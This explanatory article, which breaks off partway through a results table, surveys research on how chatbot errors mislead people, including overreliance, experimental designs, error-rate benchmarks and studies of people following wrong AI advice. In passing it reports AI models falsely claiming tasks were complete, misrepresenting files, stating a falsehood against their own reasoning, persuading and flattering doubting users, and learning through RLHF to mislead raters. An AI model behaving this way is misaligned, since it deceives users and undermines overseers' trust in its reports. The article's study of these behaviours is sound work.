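# How misleading chatbot answers affect the people who judge them

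## What does it mean for a chatbot's answer to mislead its reader?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary written language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models. Some of their answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often looks much like a right one. An answer is misleading if it leads its reader to accept something false, whether or not this was intended. Psychologists and computer scientists study how often chatbots mislead people, what makes it more likely and what helps people notice.

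Which?, a British consumer organisation, found a typical case when it tested chatbots on travel questions. When asked "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT replied that insurance is mandatory for visits to the Schengen states, the European countries that have dropped border checks between them. The legal requirement covers only people who travel on a visa, which UK residents do not need. Suppose a woman in Leeds reads this reply shortly before a flight to Spain. The sentence is grammatical, the Schengen area exists, and the rule does apply to some visitors. Nothing in the wording gives her a reason to doubt it, so she buys a policy because she believes it is legally required.

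Her loss is small, but a traveller who relied on Microsoft's Copilot could lose more. Its answer in the same tests, also false, was that passengers always get a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. In both cases the harm depends on what the reader does with the answer. If the woman in Leeds had already known the rule, the reply would still have been wrong, but it would not have misled her.

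An answer can also mislead when each sentence in it is true in some places but not others. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact tested several chatbots on questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how several models gave a single broad answer that presented one nation's rules as the rules of all four. Such an answer is accurate for readers in that nation but misleads readers where the rules are different.

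### Why wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers first adjust the parameters so that the model predicts a very large body of existing text well. They then train it on conversations, so that the likely continuation of a question is a helpful reply. Many chatbots can also search the web before they answer.

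This procedure produces style and facts in the same way. Correct grammar, an even tone and the usual shape of an expert's explanation occur millions of times in the training text, so the model almost always reproduces them. A particular fact, such as which travellers need insurance at which border, may appear rarely, in conflicting versions, or only in an outdated one. When the model has not learned the fact, it still produces a plausible continuation in the same style as the rest of the answer. People who do not know a subject tend to hesitate or keep to generalities, and readers are used to watching for these signs, but they are a poor guide to whether a chatbot's answer is reliable.

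Models have some information about their own uncertainty, but their answers may not express it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report published with the model in July, mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

An answer can mislead its reader without any intention to deceive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports one score for intentional deception of users and separate scores for misrepresenting the contents of a file, leaving out facts that the user would clearly find important, and claiming that a task is complete when it is not. A user who believes a false report that a task is finished is equally mistaken whether or not the model meant to deceive.

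Some cases come closer to lying. The MASK test checks whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure. When instructed to, Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was faked, although its reasoning trace (the intermediate text a model produces before its final answer) identified the claim as false. It is hard to say whether this amounts to intent, and the definition of a misleading answer doesn't settle the question because it covers only the effect on the reader.

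### Three ways of judging an answer

An evaluation task is any task in which a person judges an AI answer. Experimenters mostly use three kinds, which put the reader in different positions.

One is marking, in which the experimenter shows the woman in Leeds the claim about Schengen insurance and she must label it correct or incorrect. Researchers can use many such verdicts to calculate, for example, a false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept. Full Fact's staff did this job professionally. They asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, then scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Unlike an ordinary reader, they had benchmark answers to compare with.

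In everyday use, people more often treat a chatbot's answer as advice on a question of their own. The woman deciding whether to buy a policy, for example, can adopt the answer, ignore it or use part of it. An experimenter can compare her final decision with what people decide without the advice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a study of this kind from the Yale School of Medicine, in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes with AI-generated drafts at hand. The students generally kept up the quality of their notes, even though the drafts often omitted important details such as how long a symptom had lasted.

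In the remaining task, the reader picks the better of two replies. In one reply, insurance is mandatory throughout the Schengen area; in the other, it depends on whether the traveller needs a visa. The reader never has to say that either reply is true, and she must normally pick one even if both are wrong. She can also see from the disagreement which claim to check, which she couldn't do with a single answer.

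Choices of this last kind matter beyond the laboratory because developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer pays people to compare pairs of answers, then fits a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's score is two points higher, it is about 88%. The developer then adjusts the chat model so that its answers get high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. If people approve wrong answers because they look right, the reward model learns to give such answers higher scores.

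Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, argues that developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and completed tasks, none of which is the same as truth. He told Axios that the resulting systems are "plausibility engines". This description is somewhat one-sided, since developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check without anyone's approval. How far training on approval makes models more misleading is an empirical question.

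### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means using an AI answer when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means using the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones, so a person who rejects every answer never overrelies but also gets nothing from the tool. Overreliance is defined by the outcome, and a reasonable person can still overrely. If a chatbot is right nineteen times out of twenty and checking an answer takes ten minutes, it is reasonable to skip the check on minor questions, even though this will mean using a wrong answer about one time in twenty.

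The problem is older than chatbots. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied people who worked with automated aids, including airline pilots. They used the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of looking for information oneself. They described errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no signal. For example, a pilot might overlook a gauge that shows a fault because the warning system didn't go off. They also described errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong signal, such as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a warning light came on, even though the other instruments looked normal.

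The same account now appears in work on chatbots. According to the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 and quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow incorrect automated advice because they overlook cues that signal errors or because they take the system to be superior to their own judgement. Errors of commission and omission occur here too. The traveller who buys insurance that she does not legally need makes an error of commission. A doctor who never asks how long the pain has lasted, because the AI's draft note does not mention duration, makes an error of omission.

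But a chatbot's errors are probably harder to catch than a warning light's. A pilot can check the light against a gauge that works independently of it. With a chatbot, the same process produces both the claim and the reasons for it. If the model has a rule wrong, its explanation will usually contain the same error, so reading the explanation closely is no substitute for checking an independent source.

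A chatbot's response to doubt can also mislead the user. In a Harvard study that Axios describes, professionals at the Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back on answers they believed were wrong, the more the model's replies turned to persuasion, including flattery, a pattern termed "persuasion bombing". Many users know the opposite pattern, in which the chatbot apologizes instantly and then makes another error. In both cases, the user can't tell from the response whether the objection was sound.

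The reader may even be the source of the error. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) considers people who go to court without a lawyer and describe their case to a chatbot in lay terms, sometimes on the basis of a popular misconception about the law. The main risk it describes is that the chatbot will accept the mistaken premise and build on it. The paper argues that this is likely but does not measure how often it happens. The person would then get their own mistake back in better prose, with what looks like independent support.

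### How often current models are wrong

How often a chatbot's answers mislead depends on the questions and on what the model does when it does not know, so there is no single rate. The most informative public figures come from AA-Omniscience, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's test of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Anthropic runs the test without giving the model web search. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower it.

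In the autumn 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. If c is the percentage Carbon got right, then c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54, which gives about 59% right and 5% wrong, with more than a third of the questions declined or partly answered.

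This difference matters more than accuracy to someone who believes every answer. Leaving aside partial answers and refusals, roughly one in four of Fable's answers was wrong, and about one in fourteen of Carbon's. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in the results, at 4%, but that is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all its answers. Argon cannot have got more than about half of the questions right, or its net score would have put it among the top three.

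Models have improved quickly over the past year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right only slightly more often than wrong. In a later Artificial Analysis snapshot, taken when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led on accuracy, the best accuracy was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. The comparison with autumn 2026 understates the gain because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

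A more knowledgeable model does not always give fewer wrong answers. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but slightly more likely to hallucinate factual claims. A model that attempts more questions is also more useful, but it gives readers more chances to be misled. Mythos 5.1, for example, declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

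These results come from hard questions, and everyday error rates should be lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI likewise expects error rates on such a sample to be much higher than in ordinary use.

Tests with more ordinary questions gave mixed results. The models were reliable on many of Full Fact's 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive civic topics. Their typical faults were outdated figures and missing caveats, and a handful of answers were inconsistent. Chatbots did worse on fresh rumours: when Full Fact (2026) asked them in August about fake content and false claims then circulating online, multiple models gave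 misinformation, in some cases after the charity had already published a correction. In September, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reported that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. That figure is hard to reconcile with the other results, and it is a weak guide to how often a customer would come away believing something untrue, because a failure to answer correctly need not be a confident falsehood.

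Older figures circulate widely but no longer describe current systems. A BBC study of answers about the news, covered by Tech Brew (October 2025), found significant issues in 76% of Gemini's responses, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Much of Gemini's total came from missing or wrong source attributions, which do not always leave the reader with a false belief. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues measured hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2 on questions about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites those rates as historical figures and notes that invented material was still appearing in prominent law firms' court filings in April 2026.

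Somebody at those firms had read the text and let it through. An AI reporter likewise let through quotations that a chatbot had made up, and lost his job for publishing them. The *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book on how AI reshapes reality, which its writer had also let through. Axios, which recounts both cases, suggests that people may stop checking altogether if the tools become accurate often enough. Fewer wrong answers would then reach readers, but readers would be more likely to believe each one.

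## How can an experiment show that an answer misled people?

A chatbot's invented quotations evidently misled the reporter who published them, but one case can't show how often readers accept such text, or whether he would have caught the error in a clumsier draft. To find out, an experimenter needs a gold label for each answer (the verdict treated as correct) and a comparison that separates the answer's effect from everything else that causes false beliefs.

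### Seeded errors and natural ones

A seeded error is a wrong answer that the experimenter deliberately shows participants. Suppose a researcher tells a random half of a group of British travellers that they need insurance to enter the Schengen area, and gives the other half the correct rule. Because the split is random, the two halves should start out with about the same knowledge and caution. If many more people in the first half later believe that insurance is compulsory, the wrong answer misled them.

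An experimenter may plant errors that are cruder or more persuasive than a chatbot's own. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 chat with students about physics, probability and logic. They instructed it to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as possible and allowed it to state falsehoods. This shows how far a model can talk people out of a right answer when it is told to. A model that is simply mistaken has no such instruction, so its errors could well have a smaller effect.

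Other researchers use the errors that a model makes by itself. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes how the errors in each one arose. It lists one by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used a language model as a medical assistant across ten clinical scenarios. Such errors are realistic but not random. Models tend to fail on difficult or obscure questions, which readers usually know little about too. A high acceptance rate may therefore reflect readers' unfamiliarity with the subject more than anything in the text.

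Experiments that use natural errors also need very accurate gold labels. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. On their 336 trivia questions, automatic and human scoring agreed 97% of the time. A 3% error in the labels would hardly matter if half the answers were wrong. But if only 50 answers in 1,000 were wrong and the labels erred on 3% of all answers, about 28 right answers would be labelled wrong, along with about 48 wrong ones. More than a third of the supposed errors would then be right answers.

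An experiment can also keep the raters and questions the same and change the model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had raters judge answers from a model before and after RLHF without telling them which version had written each answer. No rater saw the same question twice. The researchers compared false acceptance only on questions that both versions got wrong. Without this restriction, the acceptance rate for wrong answers could rise even if the model had become no more persuasive, because training might correct the obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones. With this design, researchers can attribute a difference to the training, but not to a particular change in the text, such as its length, its tone or the evidence it offers.

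### A first answer, then advice

In most experiments on AI advice, participants answer a question, see the advice and can then answer again. Psychologists developed this procedure, called the judge-advisor system, to study human advisers. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

The first answer is useful because people can be wrong without any help. Suppose the woman in Leeds already believed that she needed insurance by law, and the chatbot agreed with her. One common way of scoring counts this as overreliance, since she ended up with the same wrong answer as the AI. A newer method, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the case out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the reason: if the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on her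 own judgement. (The advice may still have made her more certain, which is why some researchers record confidence as well.)

That leaves the cases of disagreement, and the most telling are those in which the person starts out right:

right-to-wrong switching rate = switches to the wrong answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

An experiment that measures the switching rate also needs to measure the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice. Someone who never changes her mind has a perfect switching rate of zero, but she also ignores correct advice.

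*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets and found that people gave up a right first answer for wrong advice in only 20% of cases, while they gave up a wrong first answer for right advice in 34%. Most of the AI systems in those datasets were classifiers that gave a verdict or a probability, for instance on whether a skin lesion was cancerous. Chatbots can mislead people more often. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, the final question was always one that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. After chatting with a model that argued for the wrong answer, 42% of students switched to it.

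Some people who switch would have done so anyway, because they were unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. By this estimate, someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone with no idea switches half the time. In their first experiment, the student felt very unsure about the final question, so this baseline chance of switching averaged 40%. The model's success rate of 79% is less striking against that baseline, but still almost twice as high.

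Asking people to commit to an answer first may also change the behaviour that the experiment measures. They may defend that answer, whereas people often consult a chatbot because they have no answer yet.

### Choices between two answers

Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, ask a question and pick the better of two models' replies. An experimenter can use the same format by pairing a right answer with a wrong one and counting how often people pick the wrong one. People who guess would pick it about 50% of the time. The format prevents readers who approve of nearly everything from approving both answers.

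A reader's choice between two replies doesn't clearly show what she believes. She may pick the wrong reply because it convinced her or because it was easier to read. Comparing two wrong answers is useful for testing a single feature, such as an invented reference, but this shows only which version people prefer. The experimenter has to ask separately whether they think it is true.

### What the controls are for

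A group without AI shows what people would have concluded on their own. Jones and colleagues tested their two-option questions on 90 students with no adviser, who got 47% right and 53% wrong. If 60% of people who receive wrong advice on such questions end up wrong, the advice accounts for only about 7 percentage points of that. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that only compare how well people do with and without AI.

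When people's first answers are missing, the same group can be used to estimate how often people accepted the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues take the share of people who disagree with the AI when they haven't seen its advice, subtract the share who disagree after seeing it, and divide by the first figure. If 40% disagree without the advice and 30% with it, the estimated acceptance rate is 10/40, or 25%. This is an average for the group, so it can't be used to identify which individuals changed their minds.

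A group that sees only the answer lets researchers isolate the effect of whatever comes with it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed one group just the question and the model's answer, while other groups also saw a reasoning trace or some other explanation. Jones and colleagues used a one-line message naming the "correct" answer as a similar control for conversation. On questions that students had confidently got right, the message persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% for the chat.

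Palod and colleagues also chose questions that their participants couldn't check, from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. They recruited high school graduates who could follow an explanation but would rarely be able to solve the problem themselves. Someone who can solve the problem doesn't need the explanation, so a researcher learns little about the explanation's effect from her verdict. The drawback is that the results describe readers with nowhere else to look, whereas the woman in Leeds could open the government's travel advice in another tab.

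Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to read carefully. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct verdict, because people with nothing at stake may accept or reject everything just to finish. Paying for stated confidence, however, can reward exaggeration. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a rater who claimed to be certain earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one who reported 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong. Someone who was 60% sure would earn an average of $5.80 by claiming certainty, but only $3.20 by reporting 75%. Wen and colleagues warn against reading these ratings as true probabilities.

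Time limits keep effort roughly equal between groups and imitate the conditions of paid rating work, but they can also cause many of the errors. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes per question on passages of about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need well over ten minutes to read. Comparing two versions of a model under the same limit is still informative, but the absolute rate of false acceptance applies to people in a hurry.

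### The measures, and one reader in two settings

Suppose a reader judges 100 answers, half of them right, and accepts 40 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones. She then judges 1,000 answers from a better model, 950 of them right, and accepts the same shares of right and wrong answers as before. In the table, H is the share of right answers she accepts and F is the share of wrong answers she accepts. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84.

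| Measure | Formula | 50 right, 50 wrong | 950 right, 50 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers (H) | right answers accepted ÷ all right answers | 40/50 = 80% | 760/950 = 80% |
| False acceptance rate (F) | wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers | 25/50 = 50% | 25/50 = 50% |
| False trust rate | wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted | 25/65 = 38% | 25/785 = 3% |
| Discrimination (d') | z(H) − z(F) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
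| Acceptance bias (c) | −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Correct verdicts | (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers | 65% | 78.5% |
| Correct verdicts if she accepted everything | right answers ÷ all answers | 50% | 95% |

She behaves the same way in both columns, but a press release could alarm readers by reporting that she accepts half of all wrong answers, or reassure them by reporting that 97% of the answers she accepts from the better model are right. Both statements are true. The false acceptance rate measures how she treats wrong answers, while the false trust rate also depends on how many she sees. If p is the share of answers that are right, F is the false acceptance rate and H is the share of right answers she accepts, the false trust rate is F(1 − p) ÷ [F(1 − p) + Hp]. Readers can recalculate it for a different model if a study reports H and F, but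 not if it reports only the false trust rate.

The bottom rows show that when half the answers are wrong, she scores 15 points higher by being sceptical than by accepting everything. With the better model she scores 16.5 points lower, because she rejects 190 right answers to catch 25 wrong ones. That may still be worthwhile if the wrong answers concern drug doses.

Discrimination is zero for anyone who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, whether that rate is 10% or 90%. Acceptance bias measures readiness to say "correct", and a negative value means that the reader leans towards accepting. Without separate figures for the two, it is easy to mistake more acceptance for better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped participants tell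 right advice from wrong. If most of the advice is right, a combined score such as appropriate reliance goes up whenever people accept more of everything.

Different measures can rank the same groups in opposite orders. In a study by Palod and colleagues, the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust rate, 47%. The group that also read an explanation in favor of the answer accepted the largest share of wrong answers, 58%, but its false trust rate was lower, at 44%, because it also accepted many more right answers.

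Berger and colleagues calculate d' and c only from cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so their values shouldn't be compared with those from a task in which people simply mark answers right or wrong. Neither measure can be calculated directly for a participant who accepts none or all of the wrong answers, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. If each participant sees only four wrong answers, as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, many will do this, and researchers have to pool participants or adjust the counts.

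Paired choices fit the same framework. Under the standard model, a reader with a d' of 0.84 who chooses between a right and a wrong answer picks the right one about 72% of the time. Her bias toward accepting answers doesn't affect her choice, because she has to pick one of the two.

When participants give a probability instead of a verdict, researchers can also measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are in fact right. The usual method sorts the ratings into bins, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and averages the gaps:

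calibration error = sum over bins of (share of ratings in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − share of its answers that are right|

Calibration also depends on the share of answers that are right. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones and gives each an 80% chance of being right is 30 points overconfident when half are right, and 15 points underconfident when 95% are.

### Why it isn't enough to ask people whether they trust the AI

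A questionnaire on trust is far cheaper than any of these designs, but it measures an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes this distinction from older research on how people work with machines. Trust and reliance often don't match, as in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues. One group's adviser argued for the wrong answer on four questions in a row, and the students saw the correct answer after each. They noticed the errors, and at the end they rated their likelihood of following the adviser in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them had adopted its answer on the fifth question, well above the chance baseline.

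The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI because of its hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. The paper attributes this reliance to social factors that made AI easier to turn to than a human expert.

Correlations between trust and behaviour can mislead too. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more also followed its advice more overall (r = 0.43), and trust accounted for 18% of the variation. But within each of the three groups the correlation was negative, though in one it was too weak to distinguish from zero. A researcher with only the trust scores could have predicted the wrong direction.

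A better substitute is to measure how much people will pay to use a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans bid for the use of an AI tool that would earn them 50 cents if it drew a diagram correctly. The computer then picked a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Their bids determined only whether they bought, not what they paid, so they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the tool was worth. This method measures reliance before people see the tool's output, so it can't show whether they would recognise a wrong diagram.

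### Why laboratory error rates limit the results

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than ordinary use does. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right and four wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues used natural errors but picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. When every tested answer is wrong, as on the final questions in one experiment by Jones and colleagues, false trust is 100% by construction and nobody can calculate d'.

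There are good reasons to show participants more errors than a model normally makes. If a model is right 95% of the time, a participant would have to judge 1,000 answers to see 50 errors. The formula for false trust corrects for the higher error rate, but only if readers behave the same way when errors are rare, which is doubtful. Before the bidding, Anthis and colleagues showed participants ten attempts by the tool, with one, three or five failures. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively, so people who had seen more errors relied on the tool less.

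Research on visual search supports the same conclusion. Most laboratory studies put a target in 50% or 100% of trials, but people miss targets far more often when they are rare, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recounts. The effect also occurs among airport screeners and radiologists. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. About 1% of cases in that screening were cancers, and the radiologists missed 30% of the 50. They missed 12% of the same 50 in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancers. The two settings differed in other ways too, and the experiment did not concern AI advice, but a reader looking for a rare wrong answer has a similar task.

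The reader in the table might therefore accept more than half of the wrong answers once she gets used to a reliable model. If she accepted 70% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones, her false trust rate would still be only about 4%, so the change would barely show in a study that reported only that rate.

Other features of the laboratory probably have the opposite effect, making people easier to mislead than they would be elsewhere. Jones and colleagues told students not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted to it, whereas a worried traveller can look things up. Participants lose only a few cents if they are wrong. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople or crowd workers rather than people who make such decisions for a living, and seven simulated the AI. But being told to judge whether an answer is correct makes people more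 suspicious than they would be at home, and the students had also read a warning that the adviser might be wrong.

Records of real conversations have none of these artificial conditions and contain errors at their natural rate, but they show only what the user typed next. If the woman in Leeds thanks the chatbot and closes the window, the record can't show whether she bought the policy.

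## How often do people accept wrong answers from a chatbot?

In an experiment from January 2026, people who asked a chatbot for help adopted its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Rates in other experiments range from about 20% to nearly 100%, depending on what people already know, what they stand to lose and whether they have seen the chatbot make mistakes. Some people who accept a wrong answer would have got the question wrong anyway, so these rates overstate the harm.

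### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reported three experiments with 1,372 people. They preregistered all three, filing their predictions and planned analyses before they collected the data. Participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people question the first answer that comes to mind. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

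Some participants worked alone, while others could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

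The chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. Chatbot users rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, 11.7 points above the average for people working alone. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treats it as their own judgement. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a defined step, such as a multiplication, but keeps thinking about the problem. Their wider theory adds artificial cognition (System 3) to the two modes of thought that many psychologists distinguish, fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2).

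The experiments recorded people's answers but didn't measure how hard they thought. In their pooled data, Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer. This happened in 73.2% of consultations with a wrong reply. In 19.7%, people rejected the reply and solved the puzzle, and in the remaining 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. Someone who worked through the puzzle, arrived at the wrong answer of 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as surrendering. Wharton Executive Education (2026), which presents the work to managers, reports the claim that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but experiments with seven puzzles and an optional chatbot can't establish that.

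### How much of the 80% is harm?

The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people were already tempted to give. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed wrong advice would have answered incorrectly without it. Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before showing the advice, so there is no way to tell which people would have been wrong anyway.

Wrong advice reduced the share of puzzles solved by 14.3 points, from 45.8% among people working alone to 31.5% among people who received the advice.

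But that figure understates the effect on people who asked for help, because it also includes the puzzles on which they never consulted the chatbot. They consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer. If its mere presence made no difference on the rest, the whole loss came from those consultations:

14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points per consultation

People adopted about 80 of every 100 wrong replies they got from the chatbot. In roughly 27 of those 80 cases, the person would otherwise have been right, and in the other 53 they would have been wrong anyway. The assumption behind this estimate is plausible because, in the two later experiments, people who used the chatbot at most once did about equally well whichever answer it was set to give.

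Access to the chatbot helped on average. With the chatbot's answers evenly split between right and wrong, people who had access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, five percentage points more than people working alone. They gained more from right answers than they lost from wrong ones because they would have got more than half of the puzzles wrong without help. On these figures, the chatbot would have had to be wrong on about 64% of the puzzles before access to it lowered the average score, provided that people still treated its answers the same way.

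Confidence rose more than accuracy did. People working alone overestimated their performance by about 20 points, and people using the chatbot overestimated theirs by about 26.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone also did one puzzle, at a random point, without the chatbot. On that puzzle, the time limit reduced the share of people who found the right answer from 46.9% to 32.6%. When the chatbot was available, people under the limit consulted it slightly less often than people without one, and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3% against 74.6%). The limit mainly made it harder to recover from a wrong answer. In the pooled data, when people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6.2% of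 the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without a limit.

The third experiment gave about half of its 450 participants reasons to be careful. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right.

| | Followed wrong advice when they consulted | Solved without AI | Solved when AI was right | Solved when AI was wrong | Solved with AI overall |
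|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 79.8% | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 80.0% | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 57.7% | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

Money and feedback made people follow wrong advice much less often. People also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

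Even so, wrong advice did no less harm to careful people. They also did much better than the others without the chatbot, and wrong advice lowered their success rate from that higher baseline by about 19 percentage points, compared with 12 for the others. The difference between those drops could easily be chance, because each person had only one puzzle without the chatbot. But careful people no longer benefited on average from having a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They solved 63.3% of the puzzles with it and 64.2% without it.

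Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more lost more accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, lost less.

### When people could say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people said they didn't know an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made this the main outcome of five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have learned from text online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. For instance, Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams* is a cat,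 but the model's answers included a monkey, a falcon and a dove.

In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in later experiments the researchers showed replies recorded earlier. In the fourth and fifth experiments (numbered 3 and 4), they reminded participants before each question if money was at stake. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do above search results.

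| Experiment | Money at stake | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live model) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
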